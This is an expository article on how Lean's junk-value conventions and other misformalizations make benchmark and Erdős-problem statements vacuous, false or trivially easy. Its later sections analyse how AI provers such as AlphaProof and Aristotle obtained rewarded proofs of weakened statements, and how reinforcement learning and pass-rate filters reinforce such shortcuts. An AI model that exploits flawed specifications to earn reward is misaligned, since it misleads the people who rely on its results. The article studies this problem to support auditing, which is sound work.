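Junk values make a theorem easiest to prove when they fall under a "for all" in a hypothesis. FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems in Lean, includes this problem: if a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … is such that, for every positive integer n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ, prove that n divides a_n.

The condition determines the sequence. For n = 1 it gives a₁ = 2, and for n = 2 it gives a₁ + a₂ = 4, so a₂ = 2. The next values are a₃ = 6, a₄ = 12, a₅ = 30 and a₆ = 54, and each is a multiple of its index. To prove this in general, one can count strings of zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, and each consists of a shortest block, whose length d divides n, repeated n/d times. The number of strings of length n that do not repeat a shorter block therefore satisfies the same condition as a_n, so the two are equal. Rotating such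 a string gives n different strings of the same kind, so these strings fall into groups of n.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce the formal version:

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
  (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
  ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". The hypothesis `ha` covers every natural number n, and in Lean these include 0. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty (`Nat.divisors_zero`).

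The sum over an empty set is 0, and 2⁰ is 1. At n = 0, the hypothesis therefore asserts that 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies it, and the theorem is a *vacuous statement*, one whose hypotheses lead to a contradiction, so that anything follows from them. A complete proof fits on one line:

```
absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

The expression `ha 0` is the hypothesis at n = 0, `by simp` proves by simplification that it is false, and `absurd` derives any conclusion from the contradiction. The same line would prove that a_n is always odd, or that n never divides a_n. The proof doesn't use strings, rotations or the divisors of any positive number.

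Because the "for all" is inside `ha`, the hypothesis must hold for every n at once, and a contradiction at n = 0 makes it impossible to satisfy. If the hypothesis were about a single n, chosen outside it, the same contradiction would settle only the case n = 0, and the other cases would still need proof.

The conclusion has the opposite defect. At n = 0 it asserts that 0 divides a₀, which means that a₀ = 0 by Mathlib's lemma `zero_dvd_iff`. If someone restricted only the hypothesis to positive n, nothing would constrain a₀, and the theorem would be false for any sequence with a₀ = 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues remark only that the formal statement does not exclude n = 0. This understates the problem, because the omission makes the theorem trivial through its hypothesis, and correcting only the hypothesis would make the theorem false.

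A missing guard can have this effect without any junk value. CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, includes one about an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N. An early Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no natural number smaller than N is a period. But under Mathlib's definition, 0 is a period of every word, since a shift by 0 places changes nothing. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and CombiBench has since corrected them. Every operation in the early version had its ordinary value, so someone checking only for junk values would have missed the error.

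### True claims that become false

Truncated subtraction often produces the opposite problem, a true claim whose formal version is false. Problem 5164 of FormalMATH defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers, and asks how M and N are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, the set N contains everything in M and also the number 1, which it gets from b = 2. The formal statement asserts that M is a proper subset of N:

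```
theorem quantitative_reasoning_zh_blue_41 :
  {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

The statement excludes a = 0 and b = 0, but that does not help. Lean computes b² − 4b first, and for b = 1, 2 and 3 the true difference is negative, so the result is 0.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in the integers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
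| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, N is therefore the set {5, 10, 17, …}, while M is still {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The formal statement is false because 2 belongs to M but not to N, and a prover could instead show that N is a proper subset of M. A reader can easily miss this because b² − 4b + 5 is never negative, although the intermediate value b² − 4b can be. Adding the 5 before subtracting would have given the right numbers.

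Another competition problem asks for all positive integers k and n such that 7^k − 3^n divides k⁴ + n². The only solution is k = 2, n = 4, where 7² − 3⁴ = 49 − 81 = −32 and 2⁴ + 4² = 32. The formal statement, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues use as an example in their instructions to a language model that looks for errors, has natural numbers k and n:

```
theorem olymid_ref_base_3054 (k n : ℕ) :
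  k > 0 ∧ n > 0 ∧ 7^k - 3^n ∣ k^4 + n^2 ↔ (k = 2 ∧ n = 4)
```

At k = 2 and n = 4, Lean's difference is 0. By `zero_dvd_iff`, 0 divides only 0, so it does not divide 32. The left side of the equivalence is therefore false while the right side is true, which refutes the theorem.

The other direction of the equivalence, that every solution is (2, 4), is still true and is now easier to prove. Whenever 7^k is less than 3^n, truncation makes the difference 0, which cannot divide the positive number k⁴ + n². A prover can dismiss all those pairs at once and only has to deal with pairs in which 7^k is greater. The dismissed pairs include (2, 4), the intended answer, so the theorem as a whole is false.

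In a third case from the audit, a quantity P equals t² − 12t + 180 on day t, for t from 1 to 6, and the problem asks when P is 160. The answer is t = 2. But if t is a natural number in Lean, t² − 12t is 0 on all six days, so P is always 180. The formal statement, that P = 160 exactly when t = 2, is therefore false on day 2.

Rounded division can change an answer instead of removing it. One problem is to find the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, since 4/9 is less than 1/2 and 5/9 is more. Lean treats the numbers in the formal version as natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0, and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, where it becomes 1. The smallest n in Lean is therefore 9, and the claim that it is 5 is false. An author who used Lean to work out the answer before writing the theorem would have got 9, and the theorem would have been provable but wrong for the original problem.

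Division by zero can also conceal a mistake of another kind. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that

(a₁b₁ + … + a_n b_n)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·a_n²) · (b₁²/1 + … + b_n²/n).

The formal version numbers the terms from 0 to n − 1, so the weights 1, …, n become 0, …, n − 1, and the term b₀²/0 appears. For n = 1, the only term has index 0. If a₀ = b₀ = 1, the left side is 1 but the right side is 0 · 0 = 0, so the inequality fails. It would fail whatever value Lean assigned to b₀²/0, because the first factor is 0. The mistake is in the numbering. The author would have had to notice it in a system that required a proof that each denominator is not 0, but Lean accepted the statement without one.

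### A claim about a different object

Sometimes a formal statement shares only its notation with the informal one. A calculus problem in the audit asks for the indefinite integral of −1/(3 sin⁶(x/3)), which is a family of functions that differ by a constant C. The formal version has an integral sign on the left and an expression ending in "+ C" on the right. *FormalRx* points out that Lean's integral sign produces a value, not a function. Without stated limits, it means the integral over all real numbers.

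That integral is infinite, because sin(x/3) is 0 at x = 0 and the integrand is unbounded near that point. The function is not integrable, so Mathlib sets the left side to 0. The equation then asserts that 0 equals an expression plus C, and whether it can be proved depends on how C is quantified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe C as a free variable, which in a Lean theorem stands for every possible value. The equation can't hold for two different values of C, so the theorem is false. If the theorem had instead been written with "there exists C", it could be proved by choosing C to make the right side 0. Neither version requires finding an antiderivative.

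### A lemma that covers fewer cases

Vacuous and false statements are easy to spot once someone looks for them, but a junk value can also remove only some of a theorem's cases. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from AutoIP, a Lean library about recovering unknown quantities from indirect and noisy measurements. AI agents wrote the Lean code from informal statements by the human authors.

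The lemma concerns two subspaces, U and V, of a Hilbert space, which is a space, possibly infinite-dimensional, where lengths and right angles make sense. If U is finite-dimensional and dim U < dim V, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to everything in U. In three-dimensional space, for example, if U is a line through the origin and V is a plane through the origin, some nonzero vector in the plane is perpendicular to the line. This holds because being perpendicular to U imposes one linear condition for each dimension of U, and V has more dimensions than there are conditions. The informal lemma includes the case where V is infinite-dimensional, and the same argument works there.

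The agents first formalized it as follows:

```
theorem Submodule.exists_ne_zero_mem_inf_orthogonal
  {U V : Submodule 𝕜 E} [U.HasOrthogonalProjection]
  [FiniteDimensional 𝕜 U]
  (h : Module.finrank 𝕜 U < Module.finrank 𝕜 V) :
  ∃ v : E, v ≠ 0 ∧ v ∈ V ∧ v ∈ Uᗮ
```

Here 𝕜 stands for the real or complex numbers, E is the Hilbert space, and `Uᗮ` is the set of vectors at right angles to U. If V is infinite-dimensional, `Module.finrank` returns 0, so the hypothesis `h` requires the dimension of U to be less than 0, which is false for every U. The lemma is still true, but it never applies to an infinite-dimensional V, which is a substantial omission in a library mostly about infinite-dimensional spaces.

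The statement is not vacuous, since a line and a plane satisfy its hypotheses. Clason and colleagues' program generates two tasks for each statement in AutoIP, one to exhibit an instance where the hypotheses hold and one to exhibit an instance where they fail. This lemma would pass, with a line and a plane for the first task and two lines for the second. They add that it would also pass a check, used in another workflow, that traces each formal hypothesis to a phrase in the informal text. The hypothesis dim U < dim V comes from the text, and only the function that expresses "dim" distorts it. Mathlib's documentation of `Module.finrank` states the convention and refers readers to a version with infinite values, which AutoIP now uses.

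A junk value on the left side of the same inequality would have the opposite effect. Suppose the agents had left out the condition that U is finite-dimensional. Let U be the whole of an infinite-dimensional space and V a line in it. Then `finrank` returns 0 for U and 1 for V, so the hypothesis 0 < 1 holds. But only the zero vector is orthogonal to the whole space, so the conclusion fails. Without the condition on U, the lemma would therefore be false and the agents could not have proved it, whereas leaving out the infinite-dimensional case of V only made their task easier.

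### Which errors come to light

If junk values make a statement false, every attempt to prove it fails, and someone may investigate and find a counterexample. When they make a statement too easy, the proof succeeds, so there is no failure to investigate. In a library, a user may still discover the problem later. For example, someone who wants to apply the AutoIP lemma to an infinite-dimensional V has to prove `h`, and can't. But nobody applies benchmark theorems elsewhere, so one that is too easy can remain unnoticed.

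The judge in *Seed-Prover 1.5* has the same bias by design. Its instructions include a category called "Junk Value Failure", for statements that fail because of Lean's total functions. The judge is also instructed to treat the formal statement as an independent proposition, without reference to an informal original. Such a judge could reject problem 5164 after finding that 2 is missing from N, but these instructions give no grounds for rejecting the AutoIP lemma, which is true. This suits the judge's purpose of keeping the prover from wasting effort on lemmas that cannot be proved, but a favourable verdict is no evidence that a statement is faithful.

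Unprovable statements lower benchmark scores, while statements that are too easy raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that they had mechanically shown to be unprovable as written and corrected them by hand. Two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. The sample is small, and some of the defects may not have come from junk values, but the provers could solve these problems as intended and had received no credit for them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also compared ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, with a version that other researchers had corrected. The provers they tested scored lower once the weakened statements had been repaired. A benchmark with both kinds of defect can still give a plausible total score because some of the errors cancel out.

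## Which machine-found proofs have rested on a misread convention?

A statement like `algebra_56552`, which has a one-line proof, shows what a prover could exploit, but there are few documented cases of a prover doing so. Only one case below has a complete record, with a named prover, a proof that Lean accepted, and an arithmetic convention that the people involved identified as the cause. In the others, either the cause was something else or the published accounts leave out the proof. Bugs that make Lean accept a proof its kernel never checked are a different failure, because the formal statement may be exactly what its author intended.

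### The exponent 3/2

The fully documented case comes from PrimeNumberTheorem+, a collaborative project to formalize the prime number theorem and related estimates in Lean. On 9 January 2026 Terence Tao posted a list of the remaining tasks. *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (Tao 2026) described one subproject as nearly done. Its goal was to show that the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n is not highly abundant once n is large enough. A number is highly abundant if its divisors have a larger sum than those of any smaller number. For example, the least common multiple of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 12, which is highly abundant because its divisors add up to 28 and no smaller number reaches that total.

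The argument needed an inequality, which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, translated into Lean. Proving it was issue 510 on the project's list, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, supplied a proof very quickly. But Tao (2026) reported on 10 January, in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, that AlphaProof had proved the wrong inequality. In several places the Lean version divided natural numbers, which rounds down, where the informal version divided real numbers. The exponent in n^(3/2) therefore became 1 and the term became n, which at n = 10,000 is 10,000 instead of 1,000,000.

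Such a change can make an inequality easier or harder to prove, depending on where the term appears. Replacing n^(3/2) with n makes an upper bound of n^(3/2) harder to prove because the bound becomes smaller, but it makes an error bound of 1/n^(3/2) easier to prove because 1/n is larger. AlphaProof's proof establishes only that the misstated inequality was true, but Tao suggested that a human formalizer, unlike an automated tool, might have noticed that the lemma was "suspiciously easy" or oddly stated.

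The misread convention was rounded division, so the error did not involve a junk value in the strict sense. It is also harder to spot than the better-known error of writing `x ^ (1/2)` for a square root, which Lean evaluates as x⁰, because a term of size n looks normal in an inequality about n, while a square root that always equals 1 is obviously wrong in the first calculation that uses it.

Tao thought the mistake was probably his, since he had not reviewed Copilot's translation carefully enough. The translation had passed Lean's type checker and looked right to him. The error was pointed out in pull request 533, a proposed change to the project's code that corrected the statement and removed AlphaProof's proof. Tao approved it and opened issue 534 to ask for a proof of the inequality the project needed. He called the episode a minor speedbump and expected that the mistake would have surfaced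 anyway when someone tried to apply the lemma.

His expectation was conditional on the project's final theorems being stated correctly. If the next lemma in the chain contained the same `n ^ (3/2)`, the two would fit together and the mistake would carry forward. It would come to light only when a misread lemma was used to prove a correctly stated result, which in the worst case would be the final theorem.

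### A period of zero

The CombiBench problem whose hypotheses contradicted each other is C6 from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, whose shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is called ubiquitous if W contains all four of the words Ua, Ub, aU and bU. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce the early Lean version, in which three hypotheses describe the period:

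```
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last hypothesis, `hW'`, is meant to say that N is the shortest period. Since N exceeds 2ⁿ, it is greater than 0, so `hW'` applies to N′ = 0 and implies that 0 is not a period of W. Lean's `simp` command proves that 0 is a period, so the hypotheses contradict each other and the existence of n ubiquitous words follows without any argument about words. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as a proof permitted by the statement. The hypothesis should have required N′ to be positive.

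The translation allowed a period of 0, a degenerate case that mathematicians exclude when they speak of the shortest period. ByteDance's researchers had also found significant formalization issues in CombiBench, so *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports its 48% score on the benchmark "for reference" only.

### Problem 124

The most widely reported case involves one of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a public website now collects. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a repository, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements, 3,424 of which come from Erdős's problems. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the company Harmonic, gave one of the Erdős statements to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which returned a proof.

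Problem 124 starts from whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < d_k, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(d_k − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of a given base at most once.

If the powers include d⁰ = 1 for each base, a short argument shows the answer is yes. Let x be a power of any of the bases. For each base d, the powers below x are 1, d, d² and so on up to d^(m−1), where d^m is the first power that is at least x. They add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition above, these sums total at least x − 1 over all the bases. So if we introduce the powers one at a time in increasing order, each new power is at most 1 more than the total of those already in use, and the integers that can be written as sums never have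 a gap. This gives every positive integer, which is more than the question requires. If only the powers d, d², d³, … are allowed, the argument fails at the start because no sum equals 1, and the question is much harder.

Published accounts disagree about what was wrong with the formal statement. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the weakness until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only that the statement originally had an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not use. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the formalization was faithful to "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page".

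The extra hypothesis cannot explain why the proof was easy, since the same proof works without it. Alexeev compared the formal statement with the website's wording, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues compared it with what Erdős intended. The two accounts can both be right if the website's wording was itself weaker than what he intended. In that case, the fault was in the informal problem, and a perfect translation would have kept it. Junk values play no part, because the only divisions are by dᵢ − 1, which is at least 2.

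### A guard on the wrong variable

Problem 480 is a better candidate for a true junk value. It takes an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1, and asks whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

|x_(m+n) − x_m| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

The inequality means that the sequence keeps returning close to earlier values, and how close it must come depends on the gap n between the two positions. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the formal version had the guard m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0.

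That still allows n = 0. The left side is then |x_m − x_m| = 0, and the right side is 1/0, which Lean also evaluates as 0, so the inequality holds. Every positive m paired with n = 0 is therefore a solution, so any sequence has infinitely many. If Lean had set 1/0 to −1, these pairs would have failed. The author remembered to exclude 0 but did so for the wrong variable, so a reviewer who checked only that a guard was present could have missed the error.

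Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this slip among the errors that AI systems discovered during Alexeev's work on the Erdős problems, which he described in a guest post on the Xena blog in December 2025. He used ChatGPT to explain known proofs and Aristotle to turn them into Lean, and formalized solutions to about ten problems with little human intervention. The work also exposed other errors, including missing hypotheses in Problem 56. Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not reproduce the proof that exposed the error in Problem 480, so it may not have relied on n = 0.

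### Trivial versions without a published cause

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists 15 Erdős problems that the prover solved, including Problem 124. Before the test, the researchers removed problems with known formalization errors, such as 74, 590 and 591. They judged that the problems the prover solved were either relatively simple mathematically or misformalized, so that it had proved a trivial or simplified version. They left the misformalized ones off the list but do not say how many there were or what was wrong with them, so junk values may have been responsible for all of them or none.

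Even for a listed problem, it can be unclear which version the prover solved. ByteDance's 2025 list includes Problem 728. Yet *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes Aristotle's proof of 6 January 2026 as the first recognized autonomous solution by an AI system of an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. Kevin Barreto had announced a first proof two days earlier, and Aristotle produced the final one after a further exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. *Formal Conjectures* uses Problem 728 as its example of a mathematical error in the source text, so one possible explanation for the conflict is that the two provers worked from different versions of the problem.

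### A proof that exposed an ambiguous source

AlphaProof found a trivial solution for Problem 918, and the explanation is documented. A graph consists of vertices with edges between some of them, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers. The problem asks whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number ℵ₀.

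An internal draft for the repository translated this literally, taking "subgraph" to mean a set of vertices together with all the edges between them. *Formal Conjectures* recounts that AlphaProof then found a trivial solution. If ℵ₀ colours are enough for a set of ℵ₁ vertices, some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them. No edges join vertices of that colour, so the subgraph on those vertices needs one colour, not ℵ₀. No graph can therefore meet the requirement, and the answer is no for a reason unrelated to the intended difficulty.

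The corrected statement requires a chromatic number of *at most* ℵ₀. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal includes "at most", but a 1969 paper by Erdős omits it. Commenters on the problems website found a similar trivial solution for subgraphs that may leave out edges. Knowing Lean better would not have helped the people who wrote the formal statement avoid this error.

### What kinds of mistakes are to blame?

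Contributors to the repository have corrected 291 misformalizations, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts into six categories. The first three arise in translation, the fourth from details the source leaves unstated, and the last two from the source itself.

| Category | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | Problem 1054: misplaced parentheses |
| Semantic | 103 | Polynomial growth: a bound that includes n = 0 |
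| Misrepresentation | 140 | Problem 944: the set of vertices is fixed in advance instead of chosen with the graph |
| Implicit conventions | 23 | Green's Problem 58: "for large N" is left unsaid |
| Reporting | 15 | Problem 918: "at most" is lost between two papers |
| Mathematical | 1 | Problem 728 |

Errors involving junk values are semantic errors, which come from missing a subtlety in how Lean represents types or operators. *Formal Conjectures* mentions truncated subtraction as an example. But the category is broader, and none of the three semantic errors the paper prints in full involves a junk value. The figure of 103 is therefore best read as an upper limit on corrections due to junk values.

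One of the three concerns groups of polynomial growth. A group with a finite set of generators has polynomial growth if the number of elements that can be written as a product of at most n generators is at most C · n^d for some constants C and d. The first Lean version required this bound for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 the count is 1, since only the identity element is a product of no generators, but C · 0^d is 0 unless d = 0. The definition therefore forces d to be 0, so the count never exceeds C and the group is finite.

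A theorem with this definition in its hypothesis would lose nearly all its content. For example, Gromov's theorem says that every finitely generated group of polynomial growth has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index, meaning roughly that the group is close to commutative. This is a deep result, but for finite groups the subgroup containing only the identity satisfies the conclusion. Contributors fixed the definition by requiring the bound only for n > 0. As in the CombiBench problem, every operation had its ordinary value, and the error came from including 0.

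Another of the three errors involves polynomials with odd coefficients. The Lean definition required every coefficient to be odd, including those above the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. The zeros are not junk values, because mathematicians also regard x + 1 as having an x² coefficient of 0, and the only mistake was the range of the "for all" in the definition.

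The third error involves a definition with a misleading name. Problem 274 asks whether the elements of a group can be divided into non-overlapping pieces of different sizes, each a shifted copy of a subgroup. The formal version used Mathlib's `Partition` for subgroups, under which subgroups cover a group if together they generate it, even when many elements lie in none of them. Contributors wrote a new definition that requires the pieces together to contain every element.

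Errors outside the semantic category can make an open problem just as easy. Problem 1054 defines a function f on the positive integers, and the question is whether f(n)/n has an infinite limit superior, meaning that f(n)/n takes arbitrarily large values however far along one starts. Misplaced parentheses put "= ∞" inside the limit, so the Lean statement meant "f(n)/n equals ∞ for infinitely many n". Each f(n) is an ordinary number, so f(n)/n never equals ∞, and the answer to the formal question is immediately no.

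Problem 58 on Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two subsets A and B of {1, …, N}, each with at least N^0.49 elements. The question is whether some element of A plus some element of B must be composite. The formal version included every N ≥ 1. When N = 1, both sets must be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime. This refutes the formal statement but doesn't settle the question for large N, which is what Green meant. The exponent did have the type annotation that the inequality in Tao's project lacked.

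### Why the public record is thin

Proofs of faulty statements are probably more common than these cases suggest. Provers such as AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove statements in the repository, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that manual inspection of their results mainly reveals misformalizations. AlphaProof also runs on submissions before they enter the repository. Once an error is corrected, the proof that exposed it usually has no further use. The tally of 291 does not separate errors exposed by provers from those found by human reviewers.

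Announced results have had more scrutiny. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, cites an earlier system that resolved 44 such conjectures. A human reviewed all 44 for the system's developers and found no misformalizations. The developers had started from 2,649 open conjectures and asked Google's Gemini model to select 500 that were non-trivial, interesting and suited to automated proof, which may have filtered out some faulty statements. *OEIS Open* still considers it likely that some of its own conjectures are misformalized and that those are easier to resolve.

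An audit of 100 statements in the repository, most of which express known results, gives some idea of how many weak statements survive review. *Formal Conjectures* reports that 14 did not match their sources. Of these, seven were valid problems at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of the three weaker statements had a trivial shortcut. The auditors may have missed some errors, so 14 is a lower bound.

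## How does reinforcement learning teach a prover to use junk values?

Trivial shortcuts matter in training even if they are as rare as in that audit, because a prover attempts thousands or millions of statements, and the proofs Lean accepts influence the proofs it writes later.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which each training item pairs a formal statement with a description in ordinary language. A proof earns a reward of 1 or 0 based only on the formal statement, so changing the description would not change the reward.

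### How one accepted proof becomes a habit

The details of the update explain how a rare shortcut can spread. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, have their prover write 24 proofs of each statement. Lean checks them, and the training program compares each proof's reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. Suppose Lean accepts one proof out of 24. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, that proof's advantage is √23, or about 4.8, while each failure gets about −0.2. If Lean accepts 12, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. A proof that succeeds where nearly all others fail is therefore reinforced most strongly, whether it succeeds through insight or because a denominator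 is 0. The program skips any group in which all 24 proofs succeed or all 24 fail, because there is nothing to compare.

ByteDance's prover, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, gets a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean verifies and −1 otherwise. This reward does not favor short proofs, but AlphaProof's does. It subtracts 1 for every tactic, which is a single proof command, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The theorem `algebra_56552`, whose hypothesis fails at n = 0, has a one-tactic proof. If the intended argument about strings took 40 tactics in a row, it would score −40, while the shortcut would score −1. AlphaProof's search also stops at the first proof it finds, so it does not go on to the longer argument after finding the shortcut.

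AlphaProof's scheduler randomly chooses whether to try to prove or disprove a statement, and the network trains on successful proofs and disproofs. When a junk value makes a statement false, as with the claim that x/x = 1 for every real x, the disproof attempt succeeds by trying x = 0. Trying a degenerate input can therefore lead to success in both tasks.

### Where the first shortcut comes from

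Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a prover already does occasionally. A prover can easily use junk values by accident, because Mathlib states them as ordinary lemmas and marks many of them, including `div_zero` and `Nat.divisors_zero`, for automatic use by `simp`. A prover that sets n to 0 and calls `simp` can use a junk value without naming it. The same can happen with `norm_num`, which Darylgolden was surprised to find relying on 0/0 = 0.

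Human proofs give the prover examples of how to use junk values. Before reinforcement learning began, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof's network on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, and they drew 10% of each later training batch from the same steps. Voss pointed out that Mathlib's lemmas rely freely on junk values, so many of these steps probably use a junk value to handle a zero case.

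One of AlphaProof's published proofs uses a junk value legitimately. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread that Wieser started, Timothy Chow posted AlphaProof's proof of problem B5 from the 2018 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The problem is to show that a continuously differentiable function f from the plane to itself never takes the same value at two different points if its partial derivatives satisfy certain inequalities.

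AlphaProof's proof follows f along the segment between two points and shows that a certain combination of f's coordinates keeps increasing. This requires f to be differentiable along the segment. The proof gets this from the lemma `differentiableAt_of_deriv_ne_zero`, which infers differentiability from a nonzero `deriv` and so depends on the junk value. It would be more usual to cite the assumption that f is differentiable everywhere. Because the formal statement includes that assumption, all the derivatives in it are genuine and relying on the junk value does no harm.

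### A worked illustration

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a misformalized statement has an intended proof, which the prover finds in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and a junk-value shortcut, which it finds in 1 of 50. The prover makes 32 independent attempts. The chance that the shortcut appears at least once is

1 − (49/50)³² ≈ 48%,

and the chance that the intended proof appears at least once is

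1 − (999/1000)³² ≈ 3%.

On average, shortcuts outnumber intended proofs 20 to 1, so about 95% of the rewarded proofs are shortcuts.

The prover can end up using shortcuts without having a preference for them, because both proofs earn the same reward and the shortcut occurs more often. Suppose training raises the probability of both proofs by the same factor until every attempt at this statement succeeds. The shortcut then goes from 2% of attempts to about 95%, and the intended proof from 0.1% to about 5%.

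Even this assumption overstates the intended proof's chances. Training reinforces only the proofs that the prover produces, and in 97% of the first rounds the prover does not produce the intended one. Each round that contains only shortcuts makes them more likely relative to the intended proof. Once every attempt succeeds, all the rewards are equal, so comparing them does not favour the intended proof.

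### What the filters keep

Researchers often choose training statements by *pass rate*, the share of a prover's attempts at a statement that the checker accepts, because a group of attempts with identical results gives the prover nothing to learn from. Ji and colleagues used an autoformalization model to translate problems from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. Their starting prover attempted each translation eight times, and they kept the statements with a pass rate from 1/8 to 1/2. This left 3,800 statements for one of the two models they trained and 1,700 for the other. For an earlier version, *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) reports using statements with 2 to 16 successes in 32 attempts. ByteDance's researchers dropped the statements that their starting model proved more than three times and those it never proved under any of several prompts.

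All these rules remove statements that a junk value has made false, since no attempt succeeds, and statements that it has made obvious, since nearly every attempt succeeds. They keep statements whose shortcut the prover finds some of the time. For the two Leanabell rules, one can calculate the chance that a statement survives, assuming independent attempts:

| Statement | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Survives the rule "1 to 4 of 8" | Survives the rule "2 to 16 of 32" |
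|---|---|---|---|
| False because of a junk value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful but hard | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| The same theorem with a hidden shortcut | 2.1% | 16% | 14% |
| Shortcut that the prover finds fairly often | 30% | 88% | 99% |
| Obvious shortcut | 90% | 0.5% | below 0.01% |

The rows for 0.1% and 2.1% show the theorem from the illustration with and without its guard, respectively. The rule for eight attempts is about 20 times as likely to keep the misformalized version as the faithful one, and the rule for 32 attempts is about 300 times as likely. Among theorems that are too hard for the starting prover, a pass-rate filter is therefore more likely to keep those with a shortcut. For easier theorems, the effect can disappear or reverse, because the filter keeps the faithful version too and a shortcut may push the pass rate above the upper limit.

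ByteDance's filter also kept statements that the starting model could prove only after summarizing a failed attempt and trying again with the summary. The researchers then trained the prover to prove these statements directly. If the model first found a shortcut on a retry, this training can teach it to find the shortcut on the first attempt.

Hubert and colleagues continuously adjust which statements AlphaProof trains on. The scheduler favours new statements and those with mixed results. It gives lower priority to statements that AlphaProof keeps failing to prove or has proved many times in a row, and it drops any statement that AlphaProof has disproved. A statement with a shortcut is therefore selected most often while AlphaProof finds the shortcut only sometimes. Lowering the statement's priority after repeated success limits how much AlphaProof trains on any single shortcut.

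### A reward that takes junk values into account

*Seed-Prover 1.5* does describe a reward that involves an analysis of junk values, but it applies to a second model, which writes proof sketches. A sketch states several lemmas, leaves their proofs open, and derives the theorem from them. Its reward is

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7

R = −1 otherwise.

Here N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is a score from Lean for the structure of the sketch, and S_NL is a quality score that language models assign in two stages. First, a judge examines each lemma separately, and a single invalid lemma sets S_NL to −1. This is the judge whose list of junk values contains the error about logarithms. If all the lemmas pass, a model compares the sketch with a proof in ordinary language and estimates how much the lemmas simplify the problem. This model can also veto the sketch.

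The second stage is also biased towards catching false lemmas rather than easy ones, because the judge is told to check only whether a junk value makes a lemma invalid. The judge of single lemmas has to look for infinite sums without a hypothesis of convergence. The example in its instructions is a positive lower bound on a divergent sum, which is false in Lean because the sum is 0. The claim that the harmonic series sums to less than 1 is an upper bound, which is true in Lean for the same reason, so the judge would probably find it provable and let it pass.

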